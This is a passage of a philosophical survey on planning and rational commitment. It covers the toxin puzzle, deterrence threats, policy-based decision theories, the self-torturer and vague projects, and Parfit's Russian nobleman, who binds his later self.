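A sophisticated agent with the utilities in the table foresees that she won't drink, so she doesn't intend to, and she gets nothing. The reliable-plan assumption holds in one sense, because she never abandons a plan she has adopted, but it holds only because she can't adopt the most profitable plan. A naive agent might do better. If she decided to drink without asking whether she would go through with it, she might sincerely intend to drink at midnight, collect the million and then not drink.

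### Gauthier and McClennen: drink it

David Gauthier thinks a theory of rationality is wrong if it costs a rational agent a million dollars. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he starts from a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each does better if they harvest both crops together. The first farmer's crop is ready now. His neighbour will help him if, and only if, she believes he will help her next week. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, has no particular affection for her and won't need his reputation. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to him, mutual help is worth 8, and taking her help without returning it is worth 10. Once she has helped him, he does better by leaving. She can see this, and he is a poor liar, so she doesn't help and he gets 5.

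He could get 8 if he could sincerely assure her of his help. Gauthier argues that he can do this only if he believes that helping her next week will be rational, and that helping will in fact be rational. On Gauthier's view, the farmer should compare keeping his word with how he would have fared had he never given it, rather than ask which action has the best consequences from that moment on. Keeping it leaves him with 8 instead of 5, so he should help. The comparison excludes the 10 because he could not have chosen, as a single course of action, to assure her sincerely and then not help.

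To exclude foolish promises, Gauthier adds the comparison with having made no commitment. A man who promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the day to prepare for an important interview, would have been better off promising nothing, so he may stay at home. Someone who offers 100 dollars for an object that the seller would have sold for 50 has also made a mistake, but if he values the object at more than 100, he is still better off than if he had made no offer. On Gauthier's account, he should pay the full 100. If people paid only when they still thought their offer was the best they could have made, nobody would have reason to trade with them.

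By this test you should drink the toxin, because 990,000 is more than 0. Gauthier asks critics to imagine that you could satisfy the billionaire by being strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin at the appointed time. If the uncomfortable night reduced your gain by another 5,000, you would still gain 985,000, and nearly everyone would agree that this was worth doing. It would surely be better to make up your mind to drink and keep the 5,000. A critic can agree that you should make up your mind to drink but still say that *drinking* is irrational. Gauthier replies that you would then have to get around your own rationality to do well. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

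Edward McClennen, who defends resolute choice, also thinks that rationality requires drinking the toxin. According to Andreou, he and Gauthier both hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, which doesn't always mean choosing the action that best serves them. Drinking follows from this view because someone who is willing to stick to a plan she did well to adopt ends up with 990,000, while someone who always chooses the best action in the afternoon ends up with nothing.

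This is the most demanding case of resolute choice. The hyperbolic agent who waits for his 100 at least gets a larger reward, but drinking the toxin gets you nothing you didn't already have. Many philosophers think that is enough to show that Gauthier and McClennen are mistaken.

### Bratman's no-regret condition

Michael Bratman thinks plans should have some authority over later choices, but he does not think you should drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) explains that we plan because we have too little time to think everything through afresh and because we need to be able to predict what we and others will do. He therefore holds that a rational agent will sometimes stick to a plan against her preference at the time, though it is difficult to say when.

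Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, sets out Bratman's answer in two steps. The first is the linking principle, that an agent should not form an intention if she now believes that she ought rationally to revise it when the time comes. This leaves open which revisions would be rational. An agent who always followed her ranking at the time of action would give in to every temptation she foresaw, while one who always followed her ranking at the time of planning would be like a machine locked into its plan. Bratman therefore adds a no-regret condition, that she should stick to the plan if, once it is over, she would be glad that she had and would regret it if she had not.

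The retirement saver meets both halves of this condition. At sixty-five she will be glad if she saved and sorry if she didn't, so she has reason to resist the latest indulgence. The toxin case meets neither half. If you drank the toxin, you will know that evening that you would have been just as rich without being ill. You may be glad that you accepted the offer, but not that you drank. If you didn't drink it, you will be rich and well, with nothing to regret. Because you can foresee this at midnight, the linking principle implies that you should not form the intention, and you don't get the money. Bratman thus agrees with Kavka about the toxin while still defending the saver's resolve.

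Holton has a counterexample to the condition. Yuri is in love with both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with. The vows cancel each other, and everyone loses trust in him. It would clearly be rational for him to commit himself to one of the women and keep to it. But if Yuri is naturally contented, he would not regret ending up with either, so he fails the second half of the condition. If he is naturally discontented, he will be sorry whatever he does, so he fails the first half. This suggests that an agent can have good reason to keep to a plan without meeting the condition. The case doesn't support drinking the toxin, since Yuri gains something by keeping his vow.

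### A threat that has failed

Kavka first noticed the problem in nuclear deterrence. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* he describes a nation that is confident it can prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate, provided it really intends to do so. It fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff, but recognises that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* discusses the argument that retaliation comes only after deterrence has failed, so it inflicts enormous harm for no useful purpose. As with drinking the toxin, the nation has reason to intend to retaliate but no reason to do it. On Kavka's view of intentions, its leaders will find it hard to form the intention if they are both rational and moral. If they have formed it and the attack comes, they still have no reason to carry it out.

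Gauthier had defended the rationality of deterrence in the 1980s, and he admitted that his new account was embarrassing for him. In his example, two farmers maintain a lane together. Suppose that for one of them, sharing the work is worth 10, maintaining the lane alone is worth 6, and letting it fall into ruin is worth 0. Her neighbour proposes to stop helping, and she threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he does. If he stops anyway, she gets 0 by carrying out the threat, whereas she would have maintained the lane alone and got 6 if she had never made it. By the test that requires the farmer to help with the harvest, she should not carry out her threat. Since she knows this in advance, she cannot sincerely make it.

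This difference between assurances and threats follows from when the agent has to make a sacrifice. A farmer who has to honour his assurance has already received the help he wanted, whereas someone who has to carry out a threat has failed to get what she wanted and must now make a sacrifice as well.

Gauthier then allows that some threats can be rational as part of a policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Suppose our farmer has a policy of making threats like the one about the lane, and nine out of ten succeed. She gains 4 from each success, because she gets 10 instead of 6, and loses 6 by carrying out the one that fails. She is 30 better off than if she had never had the policy, so on Gauthier's account she should let the lane go. She would be 36 better off if she ignored the failure, but that would be incompatible with the policy she sincerely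 adopted. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where a single failure would lose more than the whole policy could gain. A rational agent would not carry out such a threat and so cannot sincerely make it. A threat to start a nuclear war would presumably be one of these.

Duncan MacIntosh disputes that this middle position exists. He argues that the same actions turn out to be rational under Gauthier's 1984 and 1994 theories as under the theory they were supposed to replace, so neither assurances nor threats would be rational. The 1984 theory was meant to allow both, and MacIntosh thinks a correct theory would do so.

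McClennen's verdict on the failed threat depends on what it means to have done well to adopt a plan. If it means that the plan was the best bet at the time, a resolute agent carries out the threat, however terrible, because she took the possibility of its failure into account. If it means that the plan has left her better off, she doesn't have to carry it out. The two readings agree in the toxin puzzle, because someone who drinks has already been paid. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues for judging habits of sticking to plans by their consequences, but only within limits, to avoid "rule-worship", which is following a useful rule in a case where it does no good. His no-regret condition clearly rules out retaliation here, because nobody who had retaliated for no purpose would be glad of it afterwards.

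### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists have built advance commitment into the rule for choosing. Their favourite example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her 1,000 dollars when they arrive. She has no way to make him pay, but she is very good at predicting whether people will. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. If he would refuse to pay for that reason, the driver foresees it and leaves him in the desert.

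Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might face. The agent compares policies using the probabilities it had before it learned which situation it is in, then follows the best one. The policy "pay if I reach town" costs 1,000 dollars and saves the man's life, so he pays. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same answer for a slightly different reason. The agent treats its choice as the output of its decision procedure, which the driver's prediction also depends on. So when it considers not paying, it must also suppose that the driver predicted this and drove off.

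Agents of both kinds will drink the toxin if the scanner detects the intention only in people who would go on to drink. The policy of drinking is then worth 990,000 and the policy of not drinking is worth 0. If people could sincerely intend at midnight to drink and still change their minds, the policy of not drinking could earn the million too, and these theories would no longer favour drinking.

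These theories differ from Gauthier's when a gamble turns out badly. In a riskier version of his harvest story, there is a 0.8 chance that mutual help will be worth 8 to the first farmer and a 0.2 chance that it will be worth 0. On average it is worth 6.4, which is better than the 5 he gets alone. His neighbour would refuse an offer to help her only if he is lucky. She gets 10 if he helps and 0 if he doesn't, so the offer is worth 8 to her on average, and she gets 9 without any arrangement. An updateless farmer gives an unconditional assurance and keeps it even when he is unlucky. By Gauthier's test the unlucky farmer should not help, since he would end up with 0 instead of 5, so he can't give the assurance. The updateless agent also carries out some apocalyptic threats. If a threat gains the agent 4 when it works, but fails one time in a thousand and then loses the agent 1,000, it gains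 about 3 on average, and the agent will carry it out when it fails.

Gauthier once held a similar view, that an agent must carry out a threat if it was rational to make it. He gave it up because an agent who carries out a failed threat disregards what she has learned. She believed that making the threat was the best thing to do, and she now knows that it wasn't.

A defender of policies can reply that she has learned only that she was unlucky, and that a bet at good odds is still a good bet after one loses it. This reply is weaker when the agent's first estimate of the odds was poor. The farmer's assurance is worth giving only if the chance of a good result is above 0.625, since 0.625 × 8 = 5. Suppose he guessed 0.8 when he knew little about farming and later finds that anyone who knew the district would have said 0.5. If he still judges the policy by his first guess, he will keep an assurance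 that was never worth giving. He could have included an exception for this discovery only if he had thought of it, and he would have had to judge the exception's value by the same ignorant estimates. An agent that fixes its policy earlier can benefit from more agreements, but it knows less when it chooses.

### A useful disposition and a rational act

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) accepts that people can benefit from being disposed to keep commitments even when keeping them is worse for them, and that it can be rational to make oneself such a person. He denies that this makes it rational to act as such a person does. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug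 is rational. While he is mad, the man also burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning is a side effect of a useful state of mind and does not itself deter the robber, and Parfit thinks it absurd to call it rational.

A second example challenges Gauthier's idea that past benefits can justify a sacrifice now. A man and a woman are stranded on an island, and each can read the other's intentions. He keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave her, so she protects herself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. This disposition once saved her life. One day he has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so she will soon be free if she hands it over. Over her whole life, the disposition has still been worth having, since she would have died earlier without it. Gauthier's test therefore seems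 to imply that she should keep the coconut and die. Parfit replies that she has already benefited by surviving, and refusing now will not add to that benefit.

The philosopher David Lewis had said much the same about deterrence, where he thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate even if it would not be rational to do so. Gauthier answered that we cannot consistently accept a policy while rejecting the actions it requires. According to Parfit, the policy's success requires only the intention. In the toxin puzzle, the intention earns the million and the drinking earns nothing, so we can approve of the intention and regard the drinking as its regrettable consequence.

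Gauthier's best answer to this is that a clear-headed agent can't have the intention unless she believes that drinking will be rational. Parfit grants that this may often be true, but it shows only that the belief is useful. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acts are rational only when done by someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

This part of Parfit's argument seems right, but it doesn't prove that drinking is irrational. Gauthier can reply that he isn't inferring that a belief is true because it is useful. In his view, we can judge a belief by whether it is true, however we arrived at it, but single actions have no such independent standard. He holds that an action is rational if it comes from a good way of deliberating, and that a way of deliberating is good if using it makes one's life go better. Parfit assumes that we can also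 ask whether the agent has any reason to do the act itself. If we ask this about drinking the toxin in the afternoon, it is hard to avoid Kavka's answer that the agent has none. Someone who agrees with Parfit will probably find it harder to win the million than someone who agrees with Gauthier, but Parfit never claimed that true beliefs about rationality are always beneficial.

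## The self-torturer and the unfinished book: stable goals that no single choice serves

In the toxin puzzle, a good plan fails because the billionaire pays for an intention. The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case in which the payments depend only on what a man does. His goals never change and he knows everything relevant about his options, yet he can make a thousand choices, each of which he prefers to the alternative, and end up with a result he finds unbearable.

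### A thousand steps up the dial

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the difference between one setting and the next is too small for him to feel. Under the rules quoted in White (2017), the man may try out and compare different settings at the start of each week, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or move it up by one, getting $10,000 for each move up, but he can never move it back down.

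Each week's choice looks easy to the self-torturer, because one more step earns him 10,000 dollars and he can't feel the difference. He therefore prefers stopping at setting 1 to stopping at 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. If he acts on this preference every week, he will reach 1,000 after about nineteen years, with ten million dollars and in permanent, excruciating pain. He would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

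Unlike the agent who takes the 50 on day 10, whose ranking has changed since day 0, the self-torturer never changes his ranking. In the first week he already prefers setting 601 to 600 and 0 to 1,000, and he still does when he reaches 600. He also knows what awaits him, because the weekly trials let him feel the highest settings before he has moved up at all. Quinn thought most of us resemble this man in some way. For example, someone who likes to eat but also cares about his appearance knows that one more bite won't make him look fatter, but that very many bites will.

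### Preferences that run in a circle

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The self-torturer prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, so if his preferences were transitive he would prefer 2 to 0. He also prefers 3 to 2, so he would prefer 3 to 0, and repeating this step shows that he would prefer 1,000 to 0. In fact he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to give each setting a higher number than the one below it and also give 0 a higher number than 1,000. The rule of choosing the outcome with the highest utility is useless to him, because wherever he stops there is another setting he prefers.

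A similar circle of preferences can arise with only three options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou describes Jay, who can take a very stimulating job with low pay, a somewhat stimulating job with decent pay, or a dull job with very high pay. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more interesting work. But the difference in pay between the first and the third is large enough that he prefers the dull job.

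Alex, who paid three dollars to end up with the type of computer he started with, also had circular preferences among three options. The self-torturer would lose money in the same way if, at the top of the dial, someone offered to return him to 0 in exchange for his ten million dollars plus, say, another 5,000. He would accept, and would then be back where he began, 5,000 dollars poorer and willing to start again. Theorists have also designed money pumps that work on people who correctly predict the trades they will face.

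Foresight can still save the self-torturer. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings when they are fewer than 300 steps apart, and otherwise prefers the lower. He reasons backwards from the top. From any setting above 700 he would go on to 1,000, so at 700 his choice is between 700 and 1,000, and he would stay. From any setting between 401 and 699 he would go on to 700, so he would also stay at 400, and by the same reasoning at 100. Starting from 0, he therefore goes up to 100 and stops there with a million dollars, which is a decent result. But his stopping point depends on settings he will never reach. If the dial had gone up to 1,100, he would have stopped at 200.

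The simplest way to solve the puzzle is to deny that he should want every step. If the pain at setting 1,000 outweighs ten million dollars, the harm of the average step must outweigh the 10,000 dollars he gets for it. So at least one step is not worth taking, even though he can't feel the difference it makes.

Tenenbaum answers with a single choice in *Rational Powers in Action III*. Suppose your back already hurts as much as it would at some setting on the dial, and researchers offer you 100,000 dollars, the same amount his self-torturer gets for each step, to test a cosmetic that will raise the pain to the next setting. You can't tell the two levels apart, and you have been looking forward to a new kitchen. Accepting doesn't seem irrational, whatever level your pain starts at. But if one particular step on the dial is not worth the money, accepting the offer at that level would be irrational.

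The averaging argument assumes that the harm of a thousand steps is the sum of the harms of each. This is plausible if each step does some harm that the self-torturer can't detect, but less so if the harm of pain lies entirely in how it feels. Both views have implications that are hard to believe. Those who accept the argument must hold that a man can lose more than 10,000 dollars' worth of comfort without noticing, while their opponents must hold that he can reach agony by steps none of which made him worse off. Quinn thought that simply calling the self-torturer's preferences irrational was too harsh on him and let theorists off too easily.

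### A book that needs no particular evening

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman trace the puzzle to the kind of goal the man has. They define a vague project as one that is not completed at any definite moment. Their main example is writing a book, which has five features.

1. Finishing the book takes many separate acts of work.
2. No single act is necessary, because the writer could have skipped any one of them and still have written the book.
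3. On many occasions she would prefer to do something else, since working just then is so unlikely to make a difference.
4. If she did something else every time she preferred to, she would not write the book.
5. Whenever she could work on it, she would rather do so than never write the book at all.

Suppose a writer has 1,000 free evenings before her deadline and needs roughly 400 of them to write a good book. For any plan with enough evenings of work, she would prefer a second plan that replaces one of those evenings with a trip to the cinema, because she gets to see a film and the book is no worse in any way she cares about. She would prefer a third plan to the second for the same reason, so no plan is best. Yet if she goes to the cinema whenever she prefers to, by the nine-hundredth evening it will clearly be too late to write a good book, although she won't be able to say on which evening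 it became too late.

Her goal never changed, and she never preferred a thousand films to the book. The standard proof shows that the best plan contains the best choice at each point, but that doesn't help when every plan that produces a book is slightly worse than some other plan.

The argument looks like the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if vague projects are merely instances of this paradox, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice, just as nobody thinks the heap gives us reason to revise arithmetic. Tenenbaum and Raffman tried to show that the self-torturer's problem is different, but Elson thinks their argument fails for the self-torturer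 and would not extend to most vague projects anyway. Tenenbaum maintains that a very similar puzzle can be built from repeated gambles, without vague terms.

Another objection is that the goals are not vague. According to *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), our interest in avoiding pain is merely graded, meaning that less pain is always better, and it would be strange to aim for a book that is vaguely "good enough". On this view, the writer wants her book to be as good as possible and to be done soon. Each evening's work makes the book slightly better or finishes it slightly earlier, and she can weigh this against the film as the standard model recommends.

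This seems right for writers who care about every small improvement. But some people just want to write a decent book, and Tenenbaum argues that a theory of *instrumental* rationality should not require them to want something more precise. If the theory has to allow Hume's man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, it should surely allow someone to want a book that is good enough.

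### Two options that cannot be ranked

The self-torturer can compare any two settings, but Abraham cannot say whether obeying God is better or worse than saving Isaac. Options that someone cannot rank need not be equally good. Andreou gives the example of Kay, who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month course in oil painting. If they were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course. Kay thinks seven days are better than six, but she still doesn't find the longer holiday better than the course. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

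In Broome's story of Abraham, the damage to Isaac's trust is like the seventh day at the beach. It makes turning back at the foot of the mountain worse than never setting out, but it doesn't determine how either option compares with sacrificing Isaac. Both options are therefore incommensurable with the sacrifice, so Abraham may still turn back, even though he would then have done better never to set out.

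Tenenbaum gives the example of Larry, who cannot rank a career as a professional footballer against life as a stay-at-home father. Larry spends 200 dollars on a ball and a net, changes his mind ten minutes later, and now needs a 200-dollar DVD on fatherhood. Two hundred dollars is too little to settle the choice between the two lives, so he may choose either at each point, but he has wasted the money he spent on the ball and net.

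Abraham and Larry could avoid the loss by choosing either course and sticking to it, since no available option is better than staying at home or becoming a footballer. The self-torturer's position is worse because for every setting there is a better one.

### Stopping because one planned to

Quinn's solution was resolute choice, in which the man picks an acceptable stopping point and keeps to it. Suppose he decides in the first week to stop at 60, with 600,000 dollars. When he gets there he prefers 61, as he always has, but he leaves the dial alone because that was the plan.

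The strike traveller could forget her plan overnight and still take the coach, but the self-torturer has to remember his, because it is his only reason to treat setting 60 differently from 59 or 61.

Bratman's planning theory supports the same advice. He thinks there is general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, which would stop Abraham and Larry from wasting their first steps. The no-regret condition also applies to the self-torturer. If he abandons setting 60 merely because he prefers 61, he will move on to 62 for the same reason, and eventually reach a setting at which he is sorry he didn't stop.

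However, a single exception does no harm. If the man moves to 61 and then stops for good, he is 10,000 dollars richer, feels no different and has nothing to regret. Bratman can object only if the exception will lead to others. That is a reasonable prediction about someone who has just dropped a plan for such a slight reason, but it gives a man who is sure he will stop at 61 no reason to stay at 60. In more recent work, Bratman suggests that the man may be under rational pressure to change his preference when he reaches 60, so that he can stop there without acting against it.

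Robert Nozick offered another way to change what the man wants. He thought that an action can take on some of the value of whatever it symbolises. After ten weeks, the self-torturer might come to see one more step as a symbol of all the steps that could follow, and the thought of setting 1,000 would put him off moving to 11. A dieter can refuse a second helping for a similar reason. This may well work, but it makes him count more against the step than its consequences alone justify.

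### Permission to do the less preferred thing

Tenenbaum doesn't think that the self-torturer or the writer needs a plan. His book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) presents the extended theory of rationality, which starts from actions that take time, such as writing a book, instead of the preferences or intentions a person has at a moment. Its main principle is to take sufficient means to whatever one is doing. The writer has to work on enough evenings to write the book, but not on any particular one.

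He argues that the writer may work tonight even though she would prefer to see a film, and that she must use such permissions often enough to finish the book. She would never finish if she were required always to do what she prefers, but a requirement to work at specific times would go beyond what her goal demands. She can therefore be irrational over three years without having been irrational on any evening.

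This also explains why someone can accept the offer to test the cosmetic and still refuse to turn the dial. The man with the bad back can still achieve his goal of living without much pain after a single increase in pain, but the self-torturer faces a series of increases that threatens that goal. He is therefore permitted to stop at a point where he would prefer to continue. At the highest settings, he has obviously failed to use this permission in time.

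Choosing something good enough instead of the best is called satisficing, and economists often defend it as a sensible policy for people who can't think everything through. Tenenbaum regards it as a rational ideal. There is no best mixture of writing and films, so even an agent with unlimited powers of calculation could not find one. People still benefit from plans, but only because they are bad at judging how much work is enough. A writer who distrusts herself might commit to 2,000 words a week. A stricter schedule would make her more likely to finish but would leave her less free to go out when the weather is good.

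The permissions may seem too weak to be of any use. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, supposes that he wants to read *War and Peace* over the summer but would rather go swimming each time he thinks of reading. The principle permits him to do either, so it is hard to see how it guides him. Mayr also disagrees with Tenenbaum about an author who wastes his first days watching football, then adopts some working rules and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum counts this author as rational throughout, while Mayr thinks he was irrational at first and later corrected himself. If his rationality in the first week depended on what he did afterwards, he could not have known at the time whether he was being rational.

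Tenenbaum stands by the verdict. The author finished the book by his own competent efforts and sacrificed none of his other goals, so he can't have gone wrong in pursuing it. On guidance, Tenenbaum replies that no principle settles which of two equally permissible films we should watch, and that the only rational guidance for the reader of *War and Peace* is "do it enough times." The comparison with films is only partly convincing, because there is nothing wrong with picking the same film every time, but a reader who always goes swimming never reads the book. Still, Mayr doesn't identify an afternoon on which the reader had to skip swimming, and if there is no such afternoon, a theory that specified one would be mistaken.

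John Brunero accepts much of this but doubts that a theory of instrumental rationality can begin with actions. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, he describes a man who has decided to swim in a race tomorrow. The man knows he has to intend to register, and registration is about to close, but he still doesn't intend to do it. He violates the means-end principle, yet he has not done anything towards swimming, so there seems to be no action to assess. Tenenbaum had suggested that forming an intention can count as the start of an action, followed by a gap. Brunero replies that a gap needs something on both sides, and compares this one to the hole in a doughnut that someone has eaten. He would repair the theory by letting it start from intentions as well as actions.

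In Tenenbaum's view, the swimmer has already begun if he has even turned down a party because of the race. If he has done nothing, the incoherence may lie in his beliefs about what he will do rather than in his practical reasoning.

Brunero's other main objection concerns sufficient means. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The only method she knows would work is blackmail, which she refuses to use, so she lobbies a committee and writes a detailed request without knowing whether this will be enough. She knowingly fails to take sufficient means to her end, yet she seems perfectly rational. Tenenbaum answers that her end has become *trying* to get the hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for that. Brunero thinks this excuses too much. Suppose Patty could get the hire approved just by collecting some paperwork from Mathematics Hall, but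 she has a phobia of the building and lobbies the committee instead. By Tenenbaum's reasoning, she would again only be trying to get the hire, and so would still count as rational.

Tenenbaum replies that it depends on what the phobia does to her. If it takes away her control, she is neither rational nor irrational. If it makes her believe the building is dangerous, the fault is in her belief. If it makes going there so unpleasant that she adopts the goal of avoiding it, he thinks no theory of instrumental rationality should criticise her. But she might also think she ought to go and fail to do so out of weakness of will, and he admits he still has misgivings about how his theory handles such cases. The problem also arises outside vague projects, but it suggests that the extended theory is less complete than the model it is meant to replace.

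### Which outcomes are acceptable?

Andreou agrees with Tenenbaum that the self-torturer's preferences are not irrational and that he has no best setting to aim for. But she doubts that the writer can waste three years without being irrational at any moment. A person who is stopped halfway across a street was still crossing it. Andreou suggests that a person can likewise be in the middle of frittering away her life on a particular evening, and be irrational that evening because of it. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is more like killing someone, which nobody has been doing unless the victim dies. So if the writer reforms next year, it will not be true that she was frittering away her life tonight.

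Andreou also thinks "good enough" is too low a standard. Suppose the self-torturer finds setting 0 satisfactory, but his life would be great at 20, where he would have $200,000 and little or no pain. If he stays at 0 because it is satisfactory, he seems to have made a mistake.

To explain the mistake, Andreou distinguishes two ways of evaluating an outcome. A person can compare it with another, as the self-torturer does when he prefers setting 21 to setting 20, or put it in a category such as terrible, bad, satisfactory, good or great. Even though his comparisons run in a circle, he might still consistently categorize low settings as satisfactory, middle ones as great and the highest ones as terrible. Andreou proposes that when every option is worse than some other, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely in the highest category available. A bad option is then acceptable if all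 the others are bad or terrible, but a satisfactory one is not acceptable if a good one is available.

Andreou holds Larry to a stricter standard, because he does have options that nothing else beats. Tenenbaum would call him irrational only if he changed his mind so often that he ended up without enough money. Andreou thinks he has already gone wrong by wasting 200 dollars, since he could have had either life without the waste. Her view fits most people's reaction to the story. By the same standard, Abraham's return from the mountain was also a mistake.

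Tenenbaum accepts categories within a single goal. A meal or a car can be superb or merely decent. But he asks what would determine the overall category of a combination of money and pain. He doubts that any notion of the strength of the man's desires could do this. He would have the man first revise his goals, for example to making a significant amount of money with no more than a little pain, and then stop at any setting that meets both conditions. He suspects that this may differ from Andreou's proposal largely in wording.

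Andreou's proposal explains why the man should leave 0 and why he should not go to 1,000, which his preferences between neighbouring settings cannot explain. Suppose every setting from 15 to 40 is clearly great. At 25 he still prefers 26, but both are acceptable, so he may stay or move up. Tenenbaum's theory also leaves him free to do either, and a plan to stop at 25 would settle what he should do only because he happened to choose that number. Someone who knew all his goals and knew he was rational could predict that he would stop before the pain became unbearable. But neither he nor anyone else could work out from his goals, which never change, whether he should turn the dial this week.

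## The Russian nobleman: choosing for a later self with other values

The self-torturer has only one set of goals, even though he cannot tell from them whether to turn the dial this week. Someone who expects her goals to change has to decide which set to work from. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard her husband as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

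This is precommitment, but it is harder to justify than Ulysses' ropes. The crew can ignore Ulysses because the song has clouded his judgement, and he will thank them once they have passed the island. The nobleman is calm and well informed at fifty, and he may never return to his earlier view. We criticised the retirement saver by appeal to an end she still has when she spends the money, but we cannot criticise the nobleman in this way because he no longer wants the peasants to have the land.

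### One man or two?

Most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release us from a promise we made to him, even if he first told us to ignore any later release. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So if the wife accepts that her husband's judgement is sound, she can refuse him only if she thinks that he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit thinks she can reasonably believe this. On his view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological links such as memories, intentions and traits of character. When some of these links have weakened enough over the years, we may speak of a later self.

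Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this proves too much. If a promise can bind only the self who makes it, the young Russian has no right to sign away land that a later self will inherit. His wife has also aged twenty years, so she too may be a later self who is no longer bound by her promise. If losing his ideals is like dying, she may be his widow, and then the document gives her no power to consent or refuse.

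Treating the young and the older nobleman as two people also changes the question about rational choice. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, points out that prudence requires concern for one's own future, not for other people's. If the landowner of fifty were someone else, prudence would not require the young man to consider him. Brink thinks they are the same man, because someone who revises his ideals for himself remains linked to the person he was. In that case both sets of goals are his, and we still have to ask which the young man should serve.

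### Only the goals he has now

The simplest answer is that the nobleman should serve the goals he has when he acts. Parfit calls this the present-aim theory, and the version he develops excludes desires that are themselves irrational. The theory fits the means-end principle, which also applies to goals held at a single time. On this view, it is rational for the young man to sign the document and equally rational for the older man to try to undo it.

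Thomas Nagel attacked this answer in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, lists the consequences Nagel found absurd: an agent may have no reason to prepare for something he knows he will want later, and may have reason to start something he expects to have reason to undo. Nagel thought reasons were timeless. In his example, which *Nagel's Internalism* retells, a future stay in Italy is already a reason to learn Italian. He also thought it clearly irrational to act on a passing desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow.

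A defender of present goals can reply that most of us *now* want our later desires to be satisfied, and that this present desire is a reason to learn Italian. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) uses this reply to argue that the view can account for prudence and other actions aimed at the future. But on this view, someone who doesn't care about his future has no reason to prepare for it. MacIntosh accepts this because he thinks demanding more prudence would fail to respect the reasons people have at each time.

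He also thinks that a rational agent's present and future values will conflict less often than Nagel supposed. In most cases, an agent is more likely to achieve what he values if he goes on valuing it, so he should try to keep the value. The nobleman is more likely to give the land away if he remains a socialist, so he might choose friends who will help him remain one. Brink similarly doubts that a radical young socialist is bound to become a complacent bourgeois whatever he decides now. But the nobleman signs the document in case his ideals fade despite his efforts, and if they do, the conflict remains.

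### Goals he does not have yet

Considering future goals as well as present ones works best when the goals are tastes. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines that Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so he should surely keep his £50. The standard model can handle this case as it handled the traveller's queasy stomach, because Erik can now assign a low utility to taking a ride he would hate.

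Nagel considered a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he regards both sets of values as mere preferences, he should keep open "the paths to eventual respectability". But if he regards his present values as ideals, he may be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Nagel was not sure that prudence applies to such a person.

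Parfit argues that the requirement to weigh present and future equally can't apply to ideals in its usual form. If a young radical followed it, he would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. He could allow for the chance that he won't become conservative, but he couldn't discount conservative values merely because he thinks them contemptible. Parfit considers giving both sets of values equal weight clearly irrational and perhaps logically impossible. He compares ideals with beliefs: a person can honestly say that something is true although he may later stop believing it, but while he believes it he can't treat its denial as equally credible.

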